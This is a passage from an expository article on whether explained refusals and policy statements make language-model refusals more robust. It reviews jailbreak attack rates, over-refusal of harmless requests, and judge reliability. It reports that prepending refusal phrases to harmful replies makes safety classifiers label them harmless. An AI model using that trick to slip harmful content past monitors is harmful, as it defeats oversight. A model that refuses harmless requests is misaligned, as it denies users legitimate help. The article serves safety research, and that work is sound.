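# Whether Explaining the Violated Policy Makes Language Model Refusals More Robust

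## What an explained refusal is and where the explanation can stand

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies behind these chatbots train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or theft. Some refusals include a reason. The rule behind a refusal may also appear in instructions that the user never sees. It is an open question in AI safety whether such explanations make refusals harder to undo or only make a model refuse more requests of every kind. The answer may depend on where the explanation appears.

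### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or decline them. After a question about shoplifting, it might produce an answer, a list of similar questions or an argument from a forum. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers collect requests, pair each one with a reply they would like to see, and adjust the model until similar replies become likely. A model that has gone through this stage is called instruction-tuned, and it has usually also learned to decline harmful requests.

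Developers teach a model to refuse by adding harmful requests to its training data, each with a refusal as the target reply. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe this as learning a mapping from a prompt to a target reply, where the target shows both whether to answer and how. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or score the model's replies and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer.

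Companies often write down the intended behaviour in advance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out which requests its models should decline and how, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its model Claude. Training toward such a document changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine which token is likely to come next, rather than storing rules in the model for a program to look up.

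In use, the finished model receives a single sequence of text, with markers showing where each part came from. The system prompt is the part that a company or application developer places before the user's messages to set the task, tone and limits. OpenAI divides this role between system messages, which come from OpenAI, and developer messages, which come from application developers. It wants its models to rank system messages above developer messages, and both above the user's. A system prompt does not change the model's weights, so its direct effect lasts only while the text is in the input.

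A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or frames a harmful request so that a model complies when it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in fiction or role play. Others claim a respectable purpose, switch to another language or a code, or add text that an automated search has found to work. A model that answers a plainly stated harmful request has also failed to refuse, but it has not been jailbroken.

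### Refusal statements, rationales and policy statements

A refusal statement is a short stock phrase that declines the request, such as "I can't help with that". A rationale is the part of the reply that gives the reason. Kim and Kim describe it as naming concerns specific to the request (illegality, physical harm, ethical risk). An explained refusal contains a refusal statement and a rationale, in either order.

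Each part can also occur alone. A reply with only the formula is a short refusal. A reply with only the rationale can also be a refusal, if it explains why shoplifting is wrong and doesn't give the tips. A reply can also open with an apology and then supply what the user wanted. For this reason, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify a reply by what it provides, regardless of whether it says it is refusing.

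Anthropic and OpenAI both treat declining and explaining as separate matters. Anthropic allows Claude to withhold its reasons for declining if that seems prudent, but wants it to be open about not helping. In most cases, OpenAI asks its models to explain briefly why they cannot answer in full and then give whatever safe help they can. If the user has explicitly stated an illicit purpose, OpenAI prefers a plain refusal.

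That policy complicates any comparison of short and explained refusals collected from real use. A model that follows it gives short refusals to the users with the most openly bad intentions and explained refusals in doubtful cases, so the two groups differ in more than whether a reason is given. Explained refusals are also longer and tend to offer safer help. To measure the effect of the reason itself, an experimenter has to hold the request, the length and any offer of help fixed.

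Rationales differ in kind as well. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the replies that did not comply by the reason given:

| Reason given in the reply | Share of non-compliant replies |
|---|---|
| The act is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The model's own rules or guidelines forbid it | 6% |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% |

When models explain a refusal, they seldom cite a policy in the strict sense. They are much more likely to call shoplifting theft than to mention a guideline against helping with theft. "Explaining the violated policy" therefore has to cover both the rule and the harm it exists to prevent, although the two might not work equally well. These shares only describe how models word their refusals, so they can't show which wording holds up better.

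Two rationales of the same kind can differ in how specific they are to the request. Kim and Kim use the example of a request for ways to make counterfeit money. A generic rationale calls "this kind of behavior" illegal and warns of serious consequences, while a request-specific one replaces that phrase with "counterfeiting money". The generic version would fit thousands of other requests unchanged, so it gives little information about what was wrong with this one.

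A rationale also does not prove anything about why the model refused. The model has learned to produce such text alongside refusals, and something else, perhaps a single alarming word, may have caused the refusal.

A policy statement is text in the prompt that sets out what the model must not help with, either in general terms or by harm category (a named class of forbidden content, such as fraud or weapons). Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) study policy statements, which they call safety prompts, in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. A person normally writes the policy statement for the model before the conversation starts, whereas the model writes the rationale for the user. The two need not share any wording, and sometimes they should not, because, as OpenAI points out, a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information can itself contain dangerous information.

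### One request in five versions

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives "I can't help with that" as the ideal reply to a mildly harmful request for tips on getting away with shoplifting. The same request can appear with no explanation, or with one in any of several places. The policy wording and rationale here are illustrative.

| Version | What the model reads | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
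| No explanation | "What are some tips for getting away with shoplifting?" | Open |
| Policy statement before the request | "Do not help with theft, fraud or other property crime." Then the request. | Open |
| Reminder after the request | The request. Then "Remember that you must not help with theft, fraud or other property crime." | Open |
| Short refusal | The request alone | "I can't help with that." |
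| Explained refusal | The request alone | "I can't help with that. Shoplifting is theft, and advice on avoiding detection would make it easier." |

When the reply is not fixed in advance, the experimenter changes the prompt and checks whether the model refuses. The reminder has nearly the same content as the policy statement, but it is closer to the reply and comes after any framing the user has put around the request. An application can add the reminder automatically, without showing it to the user.

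A refusal, whether short or explained, can be a reply that a finished model gives in conversation or a target reply in a training set, where it shapes how a later model responds to other requests. Much of the confusion about whether explanations help comes from mixing up these two roles.

### Robust refusal and frequent refusal

A refusal is robust if it survives attempts to undo it. Four kinds of attempt matter here. Anyone with access to the chat window can reword the request while keeping its meaning, or disguise it with a jailbreak. Someone who can train the model further, through a company's service or on a downloaded copy, may weaken its refusals on purpose or by accident. Someone with a copy of the weights can change the model's internals directly, for example by suppressing the activity that accompanies refusal. A refusal that withstands rewording might still fail after an hour of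 further training.

A model can refuse more plain requests without becoming more robust. Suppose it refuses 90 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but only 40 of the same requests when they are disguised. With a new policy statement, it refuses 99 of the plain requests and still 40 of the disguised ones. A test on plain requests would show an improvement, but anyone who disguises a request would get as much help as before. Conversely, if a model already refuses all 100 plain requests, a change in its training might raise its refusals of disguised ones from 40 to 70, and a test on plain requests would miss that improvement.

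OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives grounds for expecting such gaps. No training process can cover every situation that real use brings up, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, which then lead it astray in situations unlike those it was trained on. Kim and Kim offer a simple way to picture the second problem. They treat a prompt *x* as carrying two signals:

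φ(*x*) = φ_sem(*x*) + φ_surf(*x*)

Here φ_sem stands for what the user means and φ_surf for the surface wording. They intend this distinction as a way of thinking about the signals and don't claim that a model stores them separately. In plain harmful requests the signals usually agree, so a model can learn to refuse from either. A model that has learned to refuse at the word "shoplifting" will look safe on plain requests but miss a paraphrase that avoids the word, and it may refuse a shopkeeper who wants to prevent shoplifting.

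The shopkeeper's case is a false refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request. Any account of robustness has to include false refusals, because a model that refused everything would withstand every rewording and disguise but be useless. Measurement therefore has to separate how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability) from how readily it refuses overall (the response criterion).

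### Four routes by which an explanation could act

A model writes its reply token by token, and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

An explanation can enter this product at different points. A policy statement or a reminder becomes part of the prompt, so it can influence every token of the reply, including the first. Zheng and colleagues describe two ways this could produce more refusals. The model may have trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the policy statement may help it distinguish them. Or the model may recognise the harm but fail to act on it, and the statement may simply raise the probability of refusing, which could also lead it to refuse more harmless requests. The question for this route is whether the same model,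 with its weights unchanged, refuses more harmful requests with the statement than without it, whether those requests are disguised or plainly worded, and without refusing correspondingly more harmless ones.

The model can also write the explanation before it commits to an answer, either in the visible reply or in the hidden reasoning that some models produce first. The reasons then become context for the decision, so a model that has just written that shoplifting is theft may be less likely to go on to give tips. But a jailbreak can exploit the same mechanism by leading the model to write that the request comes from a security trainer and is therefore fine. Tests are needed to show whether writing reasons first leads to sounder decisions on disguised requests than deciding at once.

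If the reply opens with "I can't help with that", a rationale further on cannot have caused those words. It could still keep the model from complying later in the reply, and it stays in the conversation when the user tries again. How much weight it should carry there is unclear, since OpenAI gives a model's own earlier messages no authority as instructions but gives a policy statement in a system message a great deal. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the reason given may affect whether people drop a request or rephrase it. A determined user who learns what triggered the refusal also has a hint about what to hide. A test should therefore compare how long the model holds out against the same user after a short refusal and after an explained one.

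Training works differently because it changes the probabilities themselves. When the target reply is an explained refusal, training adjusts the weights to make all its tokens more likely, including those of the rationale. The argument for including a request-specific rationale is that, to predict it, the model has to learn what the request is about and why it is harmful. "I can't help with that" fits every harmful request equally well, so a model can learn when to say it from crude cues. However, a model trained on explained refusals could still learn the crude cue for the decision and a stock explanation to go with it, which would leave its refusals just as fragile.

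Explained refusals are also not unusual in training data. Of the 2,163 replies in the safety dataset that Kim and Kim used, 1,922 begin with a refusal and continue with an explanation. An experiment on explanations in training data should therefore train two models identically except for the reasons in their target replies, then compare their refusals when requests are reworded or disguised, and after further training or edits to their internals. Neither model needs to see or write an explanation during the test.

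The answer may well differ between these routes. A policy statement might stop most plain requests but do little against jailbreaks, while reasons in the training replies might leave the refusal rate on plain requests unchanged but affect how the model handles requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. The routes are also open to different attacks. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can delete the system prompt, including the policy statement. The effects of training would remain in the weights, though further training may remove them.

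## How the effect on refusals is measured

A language model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time, because most chatbots choose each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose a token other than the most likely one, and at temperature zero they always choose the most likely. An explanation may therefore shift the probability of a refusal without changing the outcome of any single conversation, so researchers need a measure that can detect that shift.

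### From one reply to a rate

The refusal probability of a request is the share of sampled replies that refuse it. If a model answers the request *x* a total of *n* times and refuses *k* times, the estimate is

p(*x*) = *k* / *n*

The refusal rate over a set of requests is the average of p(*x*) across the set.

Many safety tests sample only one reply per request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much replies vary by sending 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four models 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, replies to between 18% and 28% of the requests did not all get the same label (refusal, partial help or compliance). For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed with the verdict from all the samples 92.5% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in borderline material. Labels varied for 89% of the requests about copyrighted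 text, but for none of the 15 about self-harm.

An explanation can also change the refusal rate most on borderline requests. Suppose a policy statement raises the refusal probability for one such request from 0.6 to 0.9. With one sample before and one after, both are refusals with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the test would show no change more than half the time.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed list of refusal phrases, which avoids sampling. This measure is precise, but it misses refusals worded differently from those on the list, such as a reply that explains why shoplifting is wrong and never says "I cannot".

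The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model helps with. It is called the attack success rate when an attack disguises the requests. Researchers either average it over samples, which suits a user who asks once, or count a request as a success if any of several samples helps, which suits a user who keeps retrying. The second figure can be far higher. A model that complies 5% of the time, independently on each try, will comply at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports the second kind of figure, the share of normally refused requests that get at least one non-refusal in ten samples.

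### Why refusal and attack success do not add up to 100%

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) show in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* that the attack success rate can differ greatly from the share of requests a model doesn't refuse. They placed each of four GPT models inside five agent harnesses, which are layers of instructions and software that connect a model to scientific tools and let it work in several steps. They then sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to the models with and without the harnesses. Some requests were plain, some used role play or a change of tense, and some came from an adaptive attack that rewords a request based on the model's earlier replies. A keyword detector counted explicit refusals, and three judges built on GPT-5.5 decided whether a reply gave harmful help.

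| Model and type of request | Explicit refusals | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna alone, plain | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent, plain | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, adaptive attack | 80% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 in ChemToolAgent, adaptive attack | 6% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 alone, adaptive attack | 10% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 in CACTUS, adaptive attack | 40% | 36% |

Under the adaptive attack, refusals and harmful help moved in opposite directions, as expected. With plain requests to GPT-6-Luna, however, the DrugAgent harness removed most of the explicit refusals without increasing harmful help. About half of the replies from GPT-6-Luna alone, and about 90% of those in DrugAgent, were counted as neither refusals nor harmful help. Some of these may have been incomplete or technically wrong answers, and others may have been refusals that the keyword detector missed, but the totals don't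 separate the two.

If an explanation turned useless answers into explicit refusals, it would raise the refusal rate without preventing any harm, at least for now, whereas stopping a useful answer would prevent harm. Lee and colleagues point out that technical errors are unlikely to remain a safeguard as models improve, so turning these answers into refusals might still be useful.

How repeated samples are counted matters in their data too. With one harness, GPT-5.6-Luna gave harmful help in response to past-tense requests 22.7% of the time on average, down from 26.7% without the harness. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply in three samples rose from 36% to 40%.

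Some benchmarks classify every reply as either fulfilment or refusal. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) count any reply with substantial help as fulfilment and everything else as refusal. This correctly counts a reply that says no and then answers as fulfilment, but it also counts nonsense as refusal. When Xie and colleagues put their requests into codes and ciphers, fulfilment fell sharply for most models because they could not make sense of the text. It is safer to report separately how often the model refused, helped, or did neither.

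### Separating discrimination from readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a way to measure discriminability and the response criterion separately. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals in 13 models. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and FA (for "false alarm") the refusal rate on harmless ones. Then

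d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 0.50 becomes 0, a rate of 0.84 becomes about 1, and a rate of 0.16 becomes about −1. Discriminability, d', is the position for the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the position for the refusal rate on harmless ones, so it grows when the model refuses more harmful requests, fewer harmless ones, or both. The response criterion, c, falls when the model refuses more of both kinds of request.

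Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones without a policy statement, and 90% and 11% with one.

| | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the statement | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.84 | −1.64 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| With the statement | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.28 | −1.23 | 2.51 | −0.03 |
| With the statement, if FA had not moved | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.28 | −1.64 | 2.93 | 0.18 |

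The statement halves the number of harmful requests that get through, but d' stays near 2.5. Only the criterion changes, dropping from 0.40 to about −0.03. A developer might still accept more refusals of harmless requests in exchange for fewer harmful answers, but could probably have got the same result by simply telling the model to refuse more often. Only in the last row does the model get better at separating the two kinds of request, since it refuses more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

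The formulas fail at refusal rates of exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite, and modern models often reach these rates on plain requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction that adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. A model that refuses all 100 harmful requests then gets H = 100.5/101, for which z is about 2.58. If it refused all of 1,000, z would be about 3.29. The model refuses every request in both cases, so the gap comes only from the size of the test, and comparisons of d' near the ceiling mean little unless the sets are the same size.

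Because d' is calculated from refusals, it also doesn't directly measure whether a model recognizes harmful requests. A model may detect that a request is harmful and comply anyway, which lowers d'. Learning to offer safe help in place of a flat refusal lowers it too, because the formula counts such help as a failure to refuse. The formulas also assume bell curves of equal width for both kinds of request, which a pair of rates cannot confirm.

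The harmless requests need to be ones that a model might wrongly refuse. Almost any model will answer a request for a soup recipe, so testing on such requests would put FA at zero whatever effect the explanation had. Researchers therefore use pseudo-harmful requests, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim give the example of "How do I blow up a balloon?", which resembles the harmful "How do I blow up a house?" XSTest, a widely used set of this type, contains 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OKTest is another set of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary.

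Scores on these sets depend on what counts as a refusal. Kim and Kim do not count a partly refused or overcautious answer as compliance. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts full and partial refusals of safe prompts separately, then adds them together. Under either rule, a model that gives a warning about balloons and then a half-hearted answer fails, but it would pass if only outright refusals counted as failures. The choice of rule matters when testing explanations because they tend to add caveats.

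### Who decides that a reply is a refusal

Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of replies themselves, so they use a program, usually called a judge, to label them. One method, string matching, searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless, and sometimes as a refusal too. A language-model judge is a general model given the reply and written grading instructions, and researchers sometimes train one further for this task.

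Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with those of people. They usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Xie and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, on 4,400 labelled replies. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 replies from 32 models, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used replies to XSTest.

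| Comparison | String matching | Safety classifiers | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.79 (GPT-4o), 0.81 (a small model after further training) |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 0.54 | Not tested | 0.80 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 0.80 | 0.93 | Not tested |

String matching works well only when models refuse in stock phrases. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, it missed 41 of the 94 refusals that people had identified, mostly because the model declined indirectly. It did worse in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), catching 36% of the refusals in a set of only 50 replies, while a safety classifier caught 84%. These errors would bias a study of explanations. A short refusal almost always contains a listed phrase, but a reply that only gives reasons may contain none, so a model trained to give reasons would appear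 to have stopped refusing.

Safety classifiers that look for harm can miss refusals of harmless requests, because declining to explain how balloons work, for example, harms no one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that one such classifier usually gave lower false refusal rates than string matching for models with further training. The paper uses string matching to measure false refusals and the classifier to measure attack success. WildGuard, the classifier that did so well on XSTest replies, has a separate label for refusals.

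Language-model judges classify replies by their meaning, but they also make errors. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of questions about cultural knowledge, three people reviewed 500 replies that a small judge model had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them. Gupta and Tanwisuth had one person check 105 of their automatic labels, and that person agreed with 72. Most of the disagreements involved the "safe help" category, which is similar to a refusal that gives an explanation and offers an alternative.

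Attacks make judging replies even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran several attacks on four models and used an automatic judge to pick out the apparently harmful replies. People then labelled 6,642 of those replies and found only 1,437 harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample excluded all replies the first judge had considered harmless, including many obvious refusals, so the same judges would do better on ordinary output. The result still matters for attack success rates, because false positives accumulate when an attack makes thousands of attempts. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correcting for the judge's errors.

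Tone can also sway a judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of replies to safety-related prompts and asked 11 models whether the original or the otherwise identical apologetic version was safer. The two versions were always equally safe, but nine of the 11 models tended to choose the one with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. When the judges compared replies from two different models, which is closer to normal practice, adding the apology changed the results by at most 15 percentage points. Padding a reply without changing its meaning changed them by less than 2.5 points. These judges are now old, but the results suggest that the apology in an explained refusal biases judges more than the refusal's length does.

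### The refusal-cue shortcut

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for the same weakness in safety classifiers. Companies use these classifiers to filter their chatbots' output, and researchers use many of them as judges. They first examined the data used to train the classifiers. In WildGuardMix, a large training set, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful requests are refusals, and all of those refusals are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another training set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A classifier trained on such data could learn that a refusal phrase makes a reply harmless, even though a model can write the phrase and then produce the forbidden content.

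To test this, they took replies that people had labelled harmful, 282 from one test set and 394 from another, and inserted a refusal at the start, middle or end without changing the harmful content. The refusal was either "I cannot fulfill your request", the same sentence with an apology, or a greeting followed by a refusal. As a control, they inserted three sentences that were not refusals, including "The capital of France is Paris". They ran nine classifiers from six families and counted the harmful replies for which at least one of the three insertions changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. The table gives the results for insertions at the start of the 282 replies.

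| Classifier | Verdict changed by a refusal phrase | Verdict changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
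| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The control column shows how much any inserted sentence affects a classifier, so the gap between the columns is the part of the effect due to refusal. WildGuard and the two GuardReasoner models, which were trained on the lopsided data, have some of the widest gaps. The two Nemotron classifiers have the narrowest gaps. They were trained on Aegis2, which includes 5,200 safe replies added to the dataset that also explain harms, offer alternatives or change the subject. This fits the idea that the training data cause the shortcut, although the classifiers differ in other ways.

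The effect grew as the phrase became a more complete refusal. The fragment "fulfill your request" changed none of WildGuard's verdicts, "I cannot" changed 4.6%, the full sentence changed 21.4%, and the full sentence with an apology changed 37.7%. Even at the very end of the reply, a refusal changed 59.4% of WildGuard's verdicts on the second test set. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by switching off a small share of each classifier's internal components. Across seven classifiers, this cut the average rate of changed verdicts on the first test set from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered replies.

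This weakness can make explained refusals look safer than they are. After the refusal statement, an explained refusal may describe a danger in enough detail to be useful, or move from giving reasons to answering the request. The classifier is less likely to catch this harmful content because the response opens with a refusal. Short refusals avoid the problem because they end after the refusal statement.

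WildGuard recognised 67.4% of the harmful replies in their original form. By a rough calculation, putting the apologetic refusal in front would lower that to about 30%, assuming it didn't lead WildGuard to flag any harmful replies it had previously missed. Suppose two models each give harmful help on 10 of 100 requests, but one always apologises first. WildGuard would report about seven harmful replies for the model that doesn't apologise and three for the one that does, so the apologetic model would appear more than twice as safe even though both did the same harm.

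Feng and colleagues tested only short phrases, so we don't know how a full explanation would affect these classifiers. Their closest test used the control sentence "This topic involves safety considerations", which changed 0.7% of WildGuard's verdicts and 3.9% of Qwen3Guard 8B's. The plain refusal sentence had almost no effect on Qwen3Guard 8B, so some classifiers may respond more to mentions of safety than to the refusal itself. Researchers can guard against this by deleting the refusal statement and the reasons from each reply, running the classifier again on what remains, and having people read the replies where the verdict changes.

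### A design that isolates the explanation

A sound experiment compares conditions that differ only in the explanation. To test a policy statement about theft, it is useful to have at least four versions of the prompt: one with no added text, one with irrelevant text of the same length in the same place (such as a shop's opening hours), one with the bare rule, and one with the rule and its reason. The irrelevant text shows the effect of adding any paragraph, and the bare rule shows the effect of an instruction without an explanation. Only the difference in results between the last two versions can be attributed to the reason.

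To rule out length as the cause of any difference between the effects of rationales and refusal statements, Kim and Kim trained one set of models on rationales cut to a single sentence. These averaged about 98 characters, compared with 89 for the refusal statements. In another control, they put the same polite, irrelevant sentence before every rationale to test the effect of a fixed opening that contains no refusal.

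Each explanation should also be tested in several wordings. If only one is tested and refusals rise, the cause may be an alarming word rather than the reason given. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three versions of the prompt for every condition. Experimenters should report the average over the versions and the spread between them, because picking the version with the largest effect exaggerates the result.

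Every version should face the same requests, which removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder than others. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests without an explanation and 88 of 100 with one. If the two sets of requests were separate, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.2 percentage points and a 95% interval would run from roughly −2 to 18, so the explanation might have had no effect. If the requests were the same, and ten changed from compliance to refusal while two changed back, the standard error would be about 3.4 points and the interval would run from about 1 to 15. Where possible, each harmful request should also be matched with a pseudo-harmful one that uses similar vocabulary, so that a model can't do well on both by reacting to single words.

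Rates near zero need particular care. For a rate *p* measured on *n* requests, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a harmful compliance rate of 5% on 100 requests, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors to each side, runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. The Wilson interval, which Larsen uses, is more accurate for rates this close to zero and runs from about 2.2% to 11.2%. A test of this size couldn't reliably tell a model that helps with 5% of harmful requests from one that helps with 10%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take about 475 requests.

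Sampling each request more often cannot replace adding more requests, because 20 replies to each of 50 requests do not show how a model would respond to a different one. Lee and colleagues state that their standard errors describe how much the results varied over three runs on the same 50 requests, and that these errors leave out the uncertainty from the choice of requests and from the judges.

Estimates of discriminability (d') are even less certain, because d' combines two rates. In the worked example, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the standard error of d' is about 0.26, so a measured value of 2.49 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0. The real improvement in the last row of that table, from 2.49 to 2.93, would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

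## Stating the policy in the prompt

Stating a policy in the prompt is the easiest way to explain it to a model, because it requires no retraining. Meta and Mistral AI both wrote official safety prompts for their early chat models. Such prompts usually produce more refusals, but they may not make the model any better at telling which requests it should refuse.

### Recognising harm or refusing more readily

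In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested their two explanations for the extra refusals. If a policy statement helps a model recognise harm (the recognition hypothesis), discriminability (d') should rise. If it only makes the model more ready to refuse (the readiness hypothesis), the response criterion (c) should fall and d' should not change.

They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that share a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. From these they kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions of nearly equal length. They put each question to eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters, first with no policy statement and then with each of three policy statements, and sampled 20 replies each time. They used a safety classifier to judge the replies to harmful questions and string matching to identify refusals of harmless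 ones.

One of the three statements was Meta's official prompt for Llama 2, which tells the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". Another was a lightly edited version of Mistral's official prompt. The third, the short prompt, kept only the opening of Meta's, which asks the model to be as helpful as possible "while being safe". In the table, the number before each slash is how many of the 100 harmful questions got at least one harmful answer in 20 tries. The number after it is how many of the 100 harmless questions got at least one refusal.

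| Model | No statement | Meta's prompt | Mistral's prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0 / 4 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 10 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | 4 / 6 | 1 / 20 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 21 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 / 1 | 5 / 8 | 2 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| Orca 2 | 54 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 6 | 3 / 9 |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65 / 0 | 20 / 5 | 31 / 0 | 55 / 2 |
| Mistral Instruct 0.2 | 27 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 5 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
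| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 / 0 | 12 / 2 | 21 / 1 | 29 / 1 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (December version) | 58 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 6 / 1 |

The wording mattered a great deal for some models. With no statement, Mistral Instruct 0.1 gave harmful help on 65% of the harmful questions. This fell to 55% with the short prompt, and to 20% and 31% with the other two. These figures reflect what an attacker could get by retrying. The short prompt made a larger difference to individual replies, of which 52% were harmful with no statement, 23% with the short prompt, 5% with Mistral's prompt and 2% with Meta's.

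Llama 2 Chat shows the drawback most clearly. It refused every harmful question even without Meta's own prompt, so adding the prompt could not increase those refusals, but it raised the number of harmless questions the model refused at least once from 4 to 21.

Across the pooled replies of all eight models, Meta's prompt cut harmful answers from 18.7% to 0.5% and raised refusals of harmless questions from 0.5% to 1.9%. Many developers would accept that trade. It is harder to tell whether it reflects better discrimination, because most of the models never refused a harmless question without the prompt, and d' is unreliable when a rate is zero. Only Vicuna and CodeLlama made both kinds of error without the prompt. Calculated from their individual replies, Vicuna's d' is 4.7 with and without the prompt, while its criterion falls from 0.45 to −0.37. CodeLlama's d' goes from 4.9 to 4.8, and its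 criterion also falls. These two models fit the readiness hypothesis closely. For Mistral Instruct 0.1, d' appears to rise from 3.4 to 4.6, but the true starting value could be higher because the model made no false refusals to estimate it from.

### The shift along the refusal direction

Zheng and colleagues also looked for recognition inside the models. For each token in a prompt, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They took the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the input, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to generate its first word. They then plotted the requests in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

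Even without a policy statement, harmful and harmless requests formed largely separate groups that a straight line could divide. Adding a statement did not noticeably widen the gap, but all three statements moved both groups in similar directions. A second fitted line separated requests the models tended to refuse from those they tended to answer. The refusal direction is at right angles to this line, and refusal becomes more likely along it. The statements usually moved requests partly in this direction, most clearly the harmful ones.

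This is good evidence that the statements made models more ready to refuse, but weaker evidence that they didn't help models recognize harmful requests. Few models would confuse destroying evidence with recycling, so recognition had little room to improve. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were all clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A statement might still help with requests whose harm is doubtful.

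Later work supports the distinction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a harmfulness direction that differs from the refusal direction. Shifting a model's internal state along the harmfulness direction can make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting it along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. A model can therefore become more likely to refuse a request without changing how harmful it judges the request to be, as the readiness hypothesis requires.

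### A prompt tuned to move the two kinds of request apart

If a policy statement moves every request toward refusal, a better one would move harmful requests toward refusal and harmless requests away from it. Zheng and colleagues built such a prompt with a method they call directed representation optimisation. Each word in a prompt enters the model as a list of numbers. The method adjusts these lists directly and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The adjusted lists don't have to correspond to any words.

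The method first reduces a hidden state *x* to four dimensions and scores it along the refusal direction:

f(*x*) = wᵀVᵀ(*x* − *a*) + b

Here *a* is the average hidden state, V picks out the four dimensions, and w is the refusal direction within them. A higher score means that refusal is more likely. Let Δ be the score of a request under the adjusted prompt minus its score under the original wording. The training loss is then

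−log σ(Δ) for a harmful request

−log(1 − σ(Δ)) for a harmless request

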